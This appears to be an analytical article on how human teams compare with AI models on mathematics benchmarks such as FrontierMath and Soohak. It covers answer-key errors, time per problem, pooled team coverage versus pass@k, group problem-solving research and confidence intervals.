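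If errors were as common among the 23 competition problems as in Tiers 1 to 3 generally, about ten of them were faulty. Epoch AI hasn't said which. The eight that a team solved are probably mostly sound, because a team is unlikely to reach the official answer to a hard problem if that answer is wrong. The faulty ones are therefore more likely to be among the fifteen that nobody solved, and some answers marked wrong on those problems may have been correct.

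The same doubt applies to older model results. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* described an experiment in which GPT-5 got 100 more attempts at each of ten randomly chosen problems that it had not solved in repeated runs. It solved none of them. Wrong answer keys could explain some of these failures, which looked like a limit on the model's ability.

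The effect of a correction on the human scores would depend on the kind of error. In January 2026, Epoch AI found two kinds of error in two Tier 4 problems. One problem had a faulty answer-checking program, so Epoch AI could re-grade the answers that models had already given. The other had an incorrect problem statement, so Epoch AI had to run the stronger models again on the corrected problem.

Re-grading would also work for the human teams if Epoch AI kept their answers, and it could easily change who came out ahead in 2025. One more accepted answer per team would raise the teams' average from 4.4 problems to 5.4, which would beat the model's five unless the model also gained one.

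A faulty statement is much harder to correct. A model can attempt the corrected problem the same day, whereas Epoch AI would need to bring back the participants or recruit new ones. It could instead drop such problems. If five of the fifteen unsolved problems were dropped, the team average would become 4.4/18 ≈ 24%, combined coverage 8/18 ≈ 44% and the model's score 5/18 ≈ 28%. The order stays the same, because all three figures rise in proportion. But dropping a faulty problem doesn't restore the time teams spent on it, so they might have scored higher still on a sound set of problems.

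Epoch AI does not appear to have rescored the human teams, so the 19% and 35% are still results on the uncorrected problems. The change log for the new version, which was still current in December 2026, lists changes to problems but does not mention the competition. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch AI's announcements, mentions new scores only for a selection of notable models.

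### Where the models stand now

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1 to 3, the highest score that Epoch AI reported at the June release. This is the closest current counterpart to the human result because the competition drew on the same three tiers, but the comparison isn't direct, since the model worked on nearly 300 corrected problems and the teams on 23 uncorrected ones. Still, no plausible correction would close the gap for teams working under the 2025 conditions, since even their combined coverage was only 52% after Epoch AI's generous reweighting.

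On Tier 4, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June. GPT-6 Astra has since reached 97.6%, which OpenAI rounds to 98%. Epoch AI keeps two of the 43 remaining problems public and tests models on the other 41, so Astra's score corresponds to 40 correct answers. 量子位 reported in September that Astra had also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. At least one model has now solved each problem in the tier.

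When Epoch AI published the competition results, it cautioned that a correct final answer doesn't show whether a model reasoned its way there or guessed. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that last problem, said AI systems had previously looked for numerical shortcuts, but Astra's solution was quite close to his own. His comparison is informative, though it covers only one problem. There is no team score to compare with the 97.6%, because Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, more than three months after the competition.

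## The Soohak team sessions of 2026

Most of Epoch AI's teams mixed undergraduates with subject experts, so their scores can't show which group does better on a hard mathematics benchmark. Son and colleagues gave each of their five Soohak teams a different profile, from computer science students with olympiad experience to people with PhDs. They concluded that contest training drives performance, rather than research experience. Their sessions show that five PhD holders can lose to five undergraduates on a test like this one, but provide much weaker evidence about why.

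The study was part of a rushed project to build a benchmark that the South Korean government wanted for an elimination round in a competition between AI model developers. Son and colleagues had four months in late 2025 to recruit mathematicians, collect and review their problems, and run the human sessions.

### Five teams and 79 problems

Each team had five members and nominally 4.5 hours to work on the same 79 problems. Participants could use any non-AI tools, including programming environments, computer algebra systems and internet search. The organisers banned language models and asked participants to avoid AI-assisted search features. Each participant received $340. Only final answers counted, with no partial credit.

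Thirty of the problems came from Soohak's Challenge set. Son and colleagues call the other 49 "Calibration" problems without explaining the term. These easier problems probably come from Soohak-Mini, a companion collection of 702 problems ranging from high-school olympiad to early graduate level.

| Team | Members | Main credentials | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Computer science majors with olympiad experience | 2 bronze medals and 7 honourable mentions at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | Fewer than Team C |
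| B | Mathematics majors with olympiad experience | 1 IMO silver medal, a gold and a silver from the Korean Mathematical Society (KMS), 2 medals in other contests | 30/79 ≈ 38% |
| C | Mathematics majors with IMO gold medals | 2 IMO golds and 1 silver, 2 KMS golds, 2 golds in a collegiate programming contest | 25/79 ≈ 32% |
| D | Mathematics majors, more oriented towards programming | 1 KMS silver, several medals in informatics and programming | Fewer than Team C |
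| E | Researchers | PhDs in mathematics or computer science, most with published mathematical research | Fewer than Team C |
| All teams combined | 25 people | | 40/79 ≈ 51% |

Team B solved 30 of the 40 problems that the five teams solved between them. The 20 people on the other four teams solved only ten problems that Team B did not. No team solved the remaining 39 problems, nearly half the set.

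Some of those 39 may be faulty. Son and colleagues estimate that at most 5% of Soohak's problems have substantive errors, or about four of the 79. An outside organisation checked a random sample and flagged about 5%, including some false alarms. The estimate could still be too low, as a similar early estimate for FrontierMath was.

### Seventeen minutes per problem

The sessions had the same 4.5-hour time limit as the FrontierMath competition and each day of the IMO, but the three events allowed very different amounts of work per problem.

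| Event | People working together | Problems in 4.5 hours | Person-minutes per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soohak sessions | 5 | 79 | 270 × 5 ÷ 79 ≈ 17 |
| FrontierMath competition, team of four | 4 | 23 | 270 × 4 ÷ 23 ≈ 47 |
| FrontierMath competition, team of five | 5 | 23 | 270 × 5 ÷ 23 ≈ 59 |
| IMO | 1 | 3 | 270 × 1 ÷ 3 = 90 |

Epoch AI gave its teams about three times as much working time per problem as the 17 minutes in the Soohak sessions, and an IMO contestant gets about five times as much. Even 17 minutes is a generous estimate, because it assumes that all five people work on different problems throughout. Any time two of them spend discussing a problem or checking each other's answers leaves less time for other problems.

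Each Soohak team had 22.5 person-hours. At the IMO's 90 minutes per problem, that would have been enough for 15 problems, or 19% of the set. Team B solved 30, spending at most 45 person-minutes on each on average. Many of the problems must therefore have taken much less time than an IMO problem is meant to take.

Others were plainly not. One published Challenge problem concerns the Brieskorn sphere Σ(3,5,49), a three-dimensional space. It asks how many copies of a standard four-dimensional building block are needed to make a space in which Σ(3,5,49) fits smoothly. Its author thought that the answer would be hard to piece together from the literature, and that solving the problem probably required skill with Kirby diagrams, a specialised way of drawing four-dimensional spaces. Mathematicians often spent a day or more writing a Challenge problem. A topologist's failure to solve one in 17 minutes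 is almost no evidence that they couldn't solve it in a week.

With so little time, a team's score depended heavily on which problems it tried. Son and colleagues observed that people tended to avoid long problems full of notation, even when these weren't especially difficult, while the models spread their effort more evenly. A team could therefore leave an easy problem unsolved because nobody had properly read its long statement.

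### Two ways of working

Son and colleagues report how many problems Teams B and C attempted and how many they solved. Team B divided the work among its members and cross-checked their answers. Team C emphasised parallel work and competition among its members.

| | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 38 (48% of the set) | 44 (56%) |
| Solved | 30 | 25 |
| Attempted but not solved | 8 | 19 |
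| Share of attempts that succeeded | 30/38 ≈ 79% | 25/44 ≈ 57% |

Team C tried six more problems than Team B but solved five fewer. With Team B's success rate, its 44 attempts would have produced about 35 correct answers, enough to win. The obvious explanation is that Team B's cross-checking caught mistakes. When only the final answer counts, a single calculation error can lose the problem, and having a second person check the work is a good way to find it.

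The numbers are consistent with that explanation but can't confirm it. Team B may have picked easier problems, or given up on hard ones before they counted as attempts. Checking also takes time, which might be why the team tried fewer problems. Testing whether cross-checking helps would require assigning the method at random to teams of similar ability.

Team B may not have been better than Team C, because its five-problem lead could easily be luck, however many problems both solved. The combined coverage was 40 problems, so the two teams must have solved at least 30 + 25 − 40 = 15 of the same ones. Only the problems that one team solved and the other didn't can show which team was better. These split somewhere between 15 to 10 (if both teams solved 15 of the same problems) and 5 to 0 (if Team B solved everything that Team C did). If each of these problems was equally likely to go to either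 team, a split at least as lopsided as 15 to 10 would occur about 42% of the time, and one as lopsided as 5 to 0 about 6% of the time.

The scoring rule also affects how much the difference in accuracy matters. The organisers mention no penalty for a wrong answer, so teams had good reason to submit their best guess. First Proof (2026), a test of AI systems on research mathematics, introduced negative marks in its October round to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. If the Soohak sessions had deducted a point for each failed attempt, Team B would have finished with 30 − 8 = 22 points and Team C with 25 − 19 = 6. That 16-point gap would matter more than the five-problem difference in correct answers to anyone who wants to know how far to trust a mathematician's answer.

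### Does contest training drive the scores?

Son and colleagues base their claim about contest training on the order of the teams. The two teams of mathematics majors with olympiad experience came first and second, ahead of the researchers. Son and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between the researchers and the task format, not a gap in ability. They suggest that a short session rewards quick solutions, which people trained for contests are used to finding, and that the benchmark covers so many subjects that deep knowledge of one helps with only a few problems.

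Both explanations are plausible. A specialist in algebraic geometry may be slower at an olympiad inequality than a student who solved hundreds of them two years ago. But there was only one team per profile, so nobody knows how much the score would change if five other people with the same background took the test. The FrontierMath competition gives some idea, since its teams had broadly similar mixes of undergraduates and experts but their scores generally ranged from 13% to 26%.

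If a team's profile made no difference and every order of the five teams were equally likely, Teams B and C would take the first two places one time in ten, since there are ten possible pairs. The evidence that profile matters is weaker than this figure suggests, because the explanation seems to have come after the results. If the researchers had won, an equally natural explanation would have been available.

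The order also fits the claim less well than it first appears to. Team C had two IMO gold medallists and a silver medallist, while Team B's listed credentials include only one IMO medal, a silver. If contest training were the main factor, Team C should have won. Team A's five members had nine IMO awards, none above bronze, and did worse than both. Son and colleagues attribute this to the members' lack of sustained undergraduate training in pure mathematics. They may be right, but most of the researchers had this training and still lost to Teams B and C. With five teams and at least three possible causes (contests, undergraduate mathematics and research), it is easy to find a combination that fits the results.

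The study also had no comparison group known to lack contest training. Team D, the mathematics majors without IMO awards, had medals from other contests and leaned towards programming. No contests appear in the researchers' credentials, but people with PhDs in mathematics have often competed when they were younger. At best, the study therefore compares different kinds and amounts of contest training, some of it recent and some perhaps decades old.

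A third explanation for the result is in the problems themselves. A model that Son and colleagues used to classify them labelled 401 of the 702 Soohak-Mini problems and 77 of the 340 Challenge problems as olympiad-style. If the 79 problems in the sessions were typical of those collections, then about

49 × 401/702 + 30 × 77/340 ≈ 28 + 7 = 35

of them were olympiad problems. By the same calculation, another 21 were standard undergraduate material, which leaves about 23 at graduate level or beyond. Authors of Soohak-Mini problems said that they often reworked old contest problems, for instance from the shortlist of candidates for the IMO. They kept the key trick and changed the setting. Someone who has practised on such shortlists has a head start on these problems even without a clock.

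The two explanations lead to different predictions about a longer session. If researchers lost because they were short of time, a two-day session would narrow the gap or reverse it. If they lost because nearly half of the test was olympiad mathematics, they would need a different set of problems, and more time might help everyone about equally.

Separate scores for the easier problems and the Challenge problems would make it clearer whether research experience matters. For example, a hypothetical team of students might solve 24 easier problems and one Challenge problem, while a team of researchers solves 12 and eight. The students would win by 25 to 20, but it would be wrong to conclude that research experience doesn't help with research-level mathematics. The team totals in the paper don't separate the two groups of problems, so they could hide a pattern like this.

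The Decoder's news article *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems* reported the result less carefully, under the heading "Olympiad experience beats research depth". It repeats the two proposed causes but doesn't mention that the sessions differed or that each profile had only one team.

The participants' fees came to 25 × $340 = $8,500, about 1.5% of the project's total cost of roughly $550,000. A second team for each profile would have added only another $8,500 in fees and given at least a rough idea of how much teams with the same background differ. Finding another 25 people of this calibre within four months would probably have been harder than paying them.

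### Rooms, breaks and effort

The sessions differed in more than mathematical background. Son and colleagues write that conditions "were not fully standardized across sessions" and that this may have added variance to the scores. They also noticed that people seemed more engaged when sharing a room than when working alone.

This observation is a problem for the paper's own comparison. Some participants evidently worked in a shared room and others didn't, but the paper doesn't say which teams did. If the students sat together and the researchers joined from their separate offices, the rooms might explain part of the difference in scores. If the researchers solved 22 problems and sharing a room is worth five more (again, both numbers are invented), they would have solved 27 in a shared room and beaten Team C.

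The paper also does not report how the sessions were supervised, whether they included breaks, or how long each team actually worked. The word "nominal" suggests that working time may have varied. A team that stopped after three and a half hours would have had 210 × 5 ÷ 79 ≈ 13 person-minutes per problem instead of 17. Researchers with other obligations might be more likely to leave early than students who enjoy contests, though there is no evidence that this happened.

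Pay might also have affected the groups differently. Everyone got $340, or about $76 an hour, which is good money for an undergraduate but less attractive to someone with a PhD in computer science. The paper mentions no prizes, whereas the top teams in the FrontierMath competition won them. Team C at least had internal competition to motivate its members.

Each profile had only one team, working under one set of conditions, so no statistical adjustment can separate any effect of the team's room, working time or way of dividing the work from the effect of its members' background. "Variance" therefore isn't quite the right word for these differences in conditions. If conditions varied at random within each profile, they would make the scores noisier, and adding more teams would average the noise out.

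Tool use is confounded with background in the same way. Undergraduate teams that used software more actively to calculate and check their work tended to do better, although this was a qualitative impression from four teams. It suggests another reason the same people might score differently on another day, since an organiser could easily have given every team the same software and an hour's practice with it.

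### Gemini-3-Pro against 25 people

Google's Gemini-3-Pro solved 48 of the 79 problems (60.8%) with one attempt at each. Several models beat Team B, but only Gemini-3-Pro beat the teams' combined coverage of 50.6%, so it must have solved at least eight problems that no team did. Combined coverage is a demanding comparison for a model because it pools up to 112.5 person-hours of work by 25 people.

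Accuracy alone can't explain the gap between Gemini-3-Pro and the two teams with published attempt counts. The model answered every problem, while Team B tried 38 and Team C tried 44, so neither team could have matched the model's 48 correct answers even if all of its own had been right. Team B solved 79% of the problems it tried, compared with the model's 61% on the full set, but this comparison isn't fair because Team B could skip problems that looked hard. The result shows that the model gets through a broad set of problems much faster than people, but not how the teams would have done on the problems they never reached.

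The human teams could use code and search, but the models probably could not, since the paper's list of model settings covers only output randomness, reasoning mode and context length. If so, Gemini-3-Pro's result is more impressive, and the model might have scored higher with a Python tool, which models do get in the FrontierMath evaluations.

The way the problems were chosen also puts some models at a disadvantage against the human teams. A mathematician's submission could enter the Challenge set only if large open-weight models (ones that anybody can download), such as gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3-235B, had failed to solve it, but nobody removed the problems that people could solve. Gemini-3-Pro wasn't part of the screening. About a third of the Challenge set came from another source, ScienceBench, where at least one model had solved every problem.

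How much weight can the claim that only one model beat the combined teams bear? Each model had a single attempt at 79 problems, and its results on the full collections, averaged over three attempts, are steadier. If the 49 easier problems were typical of Soohak-Mini and the 30 hard ones typical of the Challenge set, a model's expected score would be

(49 × its Soohak-Mini score + 30 × its Challenge score) ÷ 79.

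| Model | Soohak-Mini | Challenge | Expected score on the 79 problems | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 71.7% | 30.4% | 56.0% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5 | 72.2% | 26.4% | 54.8% | At most 50.6% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 70.7% | 18.4% | 50.8% | At most 50.6% |

By this estimate, two models should have beaten the combined teams and a third should have tied them. Gemini-3-Pro solved about four more problems than expected, and GPT-5 solved at least three fewer. Differences of this size are common by chance on a set of 79 problems. Gemini-3-Pro's 18-problem lead over Team B is much less likely to be due to chance than its lead over GPT-5 or the combined teams.

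The sessions also left out Soohak's Refusal set, which has 99 ill-posed problems with contradictions or missing assumptions. A solver gets credit for pointing out the flaw. No model averaged above 50% on the set, but without human results we don't know whether people would do better. In a timed contest, someone who expects every problem to have an answer might well miss the flaw too.

### What newer models would score

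Gemini-3-Pro dates from November 2025, and newer models don't appear to have public scores on the 79 problems. Son and colleagues kept the problems private, planned to release them in late 2026 and offered to test models on request in the meantime. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) used 86 Soohak problems to compare how models behave on human-written and AI-refined questions. But all 86 were Challenge problems at graduate level or above, so the results wouldn't be comparable with the team scores.

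Other tests suggest the 60.8% figure is out of date. In October 2026, First Proof gave AI systems 24 hours to solve ten research problems, and thirty experts graded the solutions. GPT-6 Astra got seven right for $36. ProofCouncil, a system that runs Astra many times, got nine right for $1,888. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, made major errors in every solution. Reviewers judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025.

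These results can't be converted into a Soohak score, because they come from written proofs rather than short answers and no human teams took part. A current model would very probably solve more of the 79 problems than Gemini-3-Pro did, but the human score will stay at 40 until someone reruns the sessions.

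## How pooling people into teams changes the score

The human score of 40 on Soohak is pooled across teams and is ten problems higher than the best team's score. The gain from pooling depends on how many teams there are and how many of the same problems they solve.

The arithmetic starts with a single problem. Suppose k solvers work on it independently, each with the same probability p of success. One solver fails with probability 1 − p and all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

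1 − (1 − p)^k

The eight FrontierMath teams solved 19% of their problems on average. With p = 0.19 and k = 8, the formula gives 1 − 0.81^8 ≈ 81%, or about 19 of the 23 problems. Together, the teams solved eight, or 35%.

### Why eight teams fell short of 81%

The formula applies to one problem, whereas 19% is an average over 23. Take a set of two problems, one that every team solves and one that no team can. The average is 50%, and for eight teams the formula predicts 99.6%, but no number of teams will ever cover more than half the set. The correct method is to apply the formula to each problem's own probability, p_i, and average afterwards, as *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) does for repeated attempts by a model:

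coverage = the mean over all problems of [1 − (1 − p_i)^k]

For a given average score, two or more solvers always solve fewer different problems between them when the problems vary in difficulty than when they are all equally hard, because a second correct answer to an easy problem adds nothing to the combined score. The eight FrontierMath teams averaged 4.4 correct answers each, or about 35 in total, but solved only eight different problems between them.

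Epoch AI reported separate results for the eight problems that need little background, which allows a rough check. The average team solved about four of these, and therefore only about 0.4 problems from the other fifteen.

| Problems | Chance per team | Expected from eight teams | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 that need little background | 50% | 8 × (1 − 0.5^8) ≈ 8 | 6 |
| 15 others | 2.7% | 15 × (1 − 0.973^8) ≈ 3 | 2 |
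| All 23 | 19% | 11 (48%) | 8 (35%) |

Separating the problems into two levels of difficulty lowers the prediction from 81% to 48%, and finer differences in difficulty could easily account for the rest. Two of the eight easier problems were not solved by any team. If each team had a 50% chance of solving a given problem, all of them would fail it only once in 256 times.

Shared gaps in knowledge have the same effect. Most participants were from Boston, so if a problem depends on a theorem that nobody there knows, adding a ninth local team won't help. The results would look the same if the problem were too hard for everyone, but a single specialist who knows the theorem might solve it.

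Teams with different gaps in their knowledge cover more problems together than teams with the same gaps. Suppose two teams each solve 20% of a set. Together they cover 20% if they solve the same problems, 36% if their successes are independent and equally likely on every problem, and 40% if they solve no problems in common, as when one team solves only topology and the other only number theory.

*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) describes overlapping attempts by a model in terms of an "effective number of independent trials". A rough equivalent for the FrontierMath teams is ln(1 − 0.35) ÷ ln(1 − 0.19) ≈ 2. Together, the eight teams solved about as many problems as two independent teams would have if the problems were all equally hard. This number reflects both differences in problem difficulty and gaps the teams shared, without separating the two.

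Models show the same pattern. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined repeated attempts by Pythia, an older family of language models, at 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. On each problem, the chance of at least one success rose with the number of attempts as the formula predicts. The average over all problems rose much more slowly, because a few problems had such low success rates that they stayed unsolved even after a very large number of attempts.

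If the p_i are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), so eight attempts leave 11% unsolved and halving that takes nine more. On a single problem with p = 0.5, by contrast, every additional attempt halves the chance of failure.

### Matching people's scores with models' scores

Combined coverage is the human equivalent of pass@k. Comparing the FrontierMath teams' 35% with o4-mini-medium's 22% therefore gives people eight attempts at each problem and the model only one.

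Extra attempts can raise a score substantially. On Soohak's Challenge problems, two more attempts raised Gemini-3-Pro's score from 30% to 44%, a slightly larger gain than the combined FrontierMath teams' lead over o4-mini-medium. If its attempts had been independent and the problems equally hard, its score would have reached 66% with three attempts. Pooling attempts can also change which model scores higher. Son and colleagues found that GPT-5-Mini narrowly beat Grok-4.1-Fast on the average of three attempts, 18.8% to 18.4%, but lost on pass@3, 28.8% to 30.9%.

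An unequal comparison can still be informative if the disadvantaged side wins. Gemini-3-Pro's single attempt beat all five Soohak teams combined, and giving it five attempts could only have increased its lead. The FrontierMath result is harder to interpret because, with eight attempts, o4-mini-medium might have scored above 35% or might have solved the same five problems every time.

These pairs give each side the same number of tries:

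| Human measure | Matching model measure | What the pair compares |
|---|---|---|
| Team average | pass@1, averaged over several runs | A typical team and a typical run |
| Highest total among k teams | Highest total among k runs | The best result from k tries at the whole test |
| Combined coverage of k teams | pass@k | Everything that k tries can reach |
| Share of problems that all k teams solve | Share that the model solves in all k attempts | Reliability |

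Part of the best team's score is luck, though people often quote it as a measure of how good the best people are. Suppose every FrontierMath team had a 55% chance of solving each of the eight problems that anyone solved, and no chance of solving the rest. The standard deviation of a team's total would be √(8 × 0.55 × 0.45) ≈ 1.4 problems, and the best and worst of eight equally able teams would typically be about four problems apart. The real totals ranged only from three to six, so the team with six may have been no better than the others. Its score should therefore be compared with the best of eight model runs. A single run would be a fair comparison for a team that the organisers had picked in advance.

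Organisers don't have to choose between the team average and the coverage of every team. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the standard estimate of pass@k for a problem that a model solved in c of N attempts:

1 − C(N − c, k) ÷ C(N, k)

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from N, and C(N − c, k) is the number of ways to choose only failures. The same calculation works for teams. If two of eight teams solved a problem, the problem scores 2/8 = 0.25 for k = 1, 1 − 15/70 ≈ 0.79 for k = 4 and 1 for k = 8. Averaging these scores over all problems gives human coverage for each k from 1 to 8, which readers can compare with a model's pass@k for the same k. The organisers only have to publish which team solved which problem.

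### Pooled answers and real collaboration

Combined coverage counts a problem as solved if at least one of the eight teams has the right answer, even if the other seven give a wrong one. A team of four or five people has no answer key, so its members have to recognise the right answer themselves. They may also combine ideas to solve a problem that none of them could have solved alone.

Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, used the pooling formula to look for such an advantage. They reanalysed an experiment from the early 1930s in which M. E. Shaw gave students three puzzles. Two were river-crossing puzzles, one with jealous husbands and their wives and the other with missionaries and cannibals, and the third was the Tower of Hanoi. Twenty-one students worked alone and the others formed five groups of four. Shaw attributed the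 groups' success to discussion. Lorge and Solomon calculated how often a group would succeed if it only needed one member who could solve the puzzle alone.

| Puzzle | Students working alone | Groups of four | Formula's prediction for groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husbands and wives | 3/21 ≈ 14% | 3/5 = 60% | 46% |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 0/21 = 0% | 3/5 = 60% | 0% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 2/21 ≈ 10% | 2/5 = 40% | 33% |

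The groups beat the prediction every time, but the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level only on the second puzzle. The prediction of zero for that puzzle is unreliable, because 21 people who each have a 5% chance of solving it will all fail about a third of the time. But even a 5% chance per person would give a group of four only a 19% chance of solving it.

Lorge and Solomon then suggested that a puzzle might have two stages, which different members could solve. Suppose 15% of people can do both stages, 15% only the first, 15% only the second and 55% neither. A random group of four then has a 61% chance of covering both stages, close to the 60% that Shaw's groups achieved on the first puzzle. Lorge and Solomon chose these percentages to match that result, so the fit is weak evidence. If 30% could do only the first stage and 30% only the second, the prediction would be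 about 82%. But the idea suits hard mathematics, where one person might reduce a topology problem to a counting problem and another might write a program to do the counting.

The psychologist Ivan Steiner examined what groups lose by working together. According to Steiner (1966), in *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity*, a group's output depends on its task and on its members' resources, motivation and coordination. Jorgensen (1973), in *Group Size*, states Steiner's model as an equation:

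actual productivity = potential productivity − process losses

A team's potential productivity is what its members' abilities would allow on a given task, and teams can fall short of it. In Max Ringelmann's early rope-pulling experiments, as Ingham et al. (1974) recount, people in groups of eight reportedly performed at only 49% of their average ability. In a mathematics session, two people might unknowingly do the same calculation, or a quiet member might have the right answer and lose the argument.

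Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues (2006), in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems*, found that groups of three, four and five cracked a secret code in fewer trials than the best of the same number of people working alone. In the code, ten letters stood for ten numbers. On each trial, participants proposed a sum in letters, such as A + B, and learned the answer in letters. They then guessed what a letter stood for and learned whether they were right. The three group sizes did about equally well. Jarrett (2006), in *Three-person groups best for problem-solving*, reports that the study had 760 participants and that pairs only matched the better of two individuals.

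*When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (Wiley and Jensen, 2006) found the same pattern with 90 students. Groups of three needed 6.7 trials on average, compared with 8.5 for the best of three individuals. Pairs needed 8.9, the same as the better of two individuals. One reason may be that groups of three monitored their work better, since only 20% repeated a sum whose answer they already had, compared with 53% of pairs and 60% of individuals. However, the study had only ten groups of three.

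Both experiments counted trials rather than minutes, but a benchmark session has a time limit. Three people who discuss each trial at length may need fewer trials without getting more done per hour.

In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) gave 196 groups of three and 234 individuals a ten-minute limit to assign students to rooms, trying to satisfy the students' preferences while obeying rules about who could live near whom. Groups scored higher than a randomly chosen individual, but slightly lower than whichever of three individuals had scored best in an earlier round. On the most complex version of the task, groups finished as fast as the fastest individual, but on simple versions they did not.

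The difference between the tasks may explain why Laughlin's groups beat their best members and these groups didn't. Feedback in the code task shows who is right, while nobody in the room task can easily tell whether a better arrangement exists. Mathematics is probably somewhere in between, because a good proof should convince a teammate who has time to read it.

A correct member doesn't always persuade the others, even on logic problems. In *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types* (Massolo and Traversi, 2025), psychology students judged whether arguments were valid, first alone and then in groups of four or five. Accuracy rose from 71% to 78%. When only one member had initially been right, the group answered correctly 27% of the time. There were only two possible answers, so some of those lone members may have guessed correctly and had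 no argument to offer.

Groups may be better at rejecting wrong ideas than at finding right ones. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, groups of four had to work out a hidden rule. They proposed the correct rule about as often as the second-best of four individuals, but avoided implausible rules as well as the best individual did. This somewhat supports the idea that cross-checking helped the winning Soohak team.

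None of these experiments used university mathematics. Neither the FrontierMath competition nor the Soohak sessions had anyone working alone, so we can't tell whether their teams gained or lost by collaborating. To find out, organisers would need to randomly assign people from the same pool to teams or solo work, and compare each team of five with the combined coverage of five soloists. With 79 problems in 4.5 hours, a team that splits the work may hardly collaborate. Its score would then be close to the sum of what five people solve on separate parts of the test.

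### Problems and teams are both samples

A score on a small set of problems can differ a lot from the score on another set of the same kind. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty for small samples. For an observed share p̂ of n problems, the 95% interval is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Result | Problems solved | 95% Wilson interval |
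|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-medium on FrontierMath | 5/23 ≈ 22% | 10% to 42% |
| FrontierMath teams combined | 8/23 ≈ 35% | 19% to 55% |
| Best Soohak team | 30/79 ≈ 38% | 28% to 49% |
| Soohak teams combined | 40/79 ≈ 51% | 40% to 61% |
| Gemini-3-Pro on the Soohak problems | 48/79 ≈ 61% | 50% to 71% |

The interval for o4-mini-medium contains both the team average of 19% and the combined coverage of 35%. But overlapping intervals can make a comparison look more doubtful than it is, because people and models worked on the same problems and an unusually hard selection would lower both scores. The problems that only one side solved are more informative. The FrontierMath teams together solved three that o4-mini-medium did not, and the model solved none that every team missed. If each of those three problems had been equally likely to be solved by only the teams or only the model, the same side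 would have solved all three one time in four.

The Wilson interval accounts for having few problems, but a team average also depends on which teams took part. It is tempting to count 8 teams × 23 problems as 184 independent results. Milletarì and Kundu show why that is wrong, using repeated attempts by an AI agent. With M tasks and N attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

τ²/M + q/(NM)

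Here τ² measures how much the true success rates differ between tasks, and q measures the chance variation between attempts at the same task. More attempts per task shrink only the second term. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points, whereas treating the 400 results as independent gave 2.5.

If we again assume a 55% chance on eight of the FrontierMath problems and no chance on the rest, τ² is about 0.069 and q is about 0.086. The standard error of the eight-team average is then 5.9 percentage points. Using infinitely many identical teams would reduce it only to 5.5, while doubling the number of problems with the same eight teams would reduce it to 4.2.

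Teams differ in ability, whereas repeated runs all come from the same model. The variance of a human average therefore has a third term, the variance in ability between teams divided by the number of teams, and adding problems doesn't reduce it. The Soohak study had one team per profile, so its results on 79 problems give a fair amount of information about those five researchers and very little about researchers in general. Testing a thousand teams on 23 problems would give a good estimate of how researchers in general do on those problems, but little information about their performance on others.

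Researchers often estimate the uncertainty in a score with a bootstrap, in which they redraw the data at random with replacement many times and recalculate the score. For a team average, they should redraw both the problems and the teams. For combined coverage, redrawing the teams gives results that are too low, because eight random draws from eight teams include only about five different teams on average, and the repeated teams add no newly solved problems.

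All of these calculations assume that the problems and teams are random samples from the populations the claim covers. Epoch AI chose its problems partly to suit the participants, and no interval corrects for that. Doubling the number of problems in the same 4.5 hours would also halve the person-minutes per problem. Organisers who mainly want a team average could give each team a different selection of problems. This would cover more problems in the same hours, but fewer teams would attempt each one, so there would be less evidence of whether it is solvable.

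## Individual solvers timed on set problems

Each participant works alone on one problem at a time, and a clock runs until they submit an answer or give up. Organisers can then see how much people with similar training differ, how long a problem takes someone who can solve it, and how many problems the same people would have solved with less time. They can also pool participants' results to count the problems that at least one of them solved. A team's score doesn't show who solved a problem or how long they spent on it, so organisers can't use it to work out individual scores.

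### Six students and twenty problems

MATH is a benchmark of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. For a rough human comparison, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues gave 20 randomly chosen problems to six university students, who had one hour and had to calculate by hand (*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, 2021).

| Participant | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Doesn't like mathematics | 8/20 = 40% |
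| Ambivalent about mathematics | 13/20 = 65% |
| Likes mathematics | 14/20 = 70% |
| Likes mathematics | 15/20 = 75% |
| Perfect score on the AMC 10, a US school contest, and several appearances at the national olympiad | 18/20 = 90% |
| Three IMO gold medals | 18/20 = 90% |

The mean is 72%, but someone could just as easily quote 40% or 90% as "the human score". In 2021 the choice hardly mattered, because the best model scored 6.9%. A model scoring 80%, however, would be above the mean and four of the students but below both olympiad contestants. Academic credentials wouldn't settle which figure to use either, since the student who scored 40% was doing a PhD in computer science.

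With 20 problems, the 95% Wilson interval is 22% to 61% for the lowest score and 70% to 97% for the two highest, so the gap between them is unlikely to be luck. The order of the three students in the middle could easily change on another 20 problems. Most backgrounds had only one person, so 65% is a weak estimate for ambivalent students in general.

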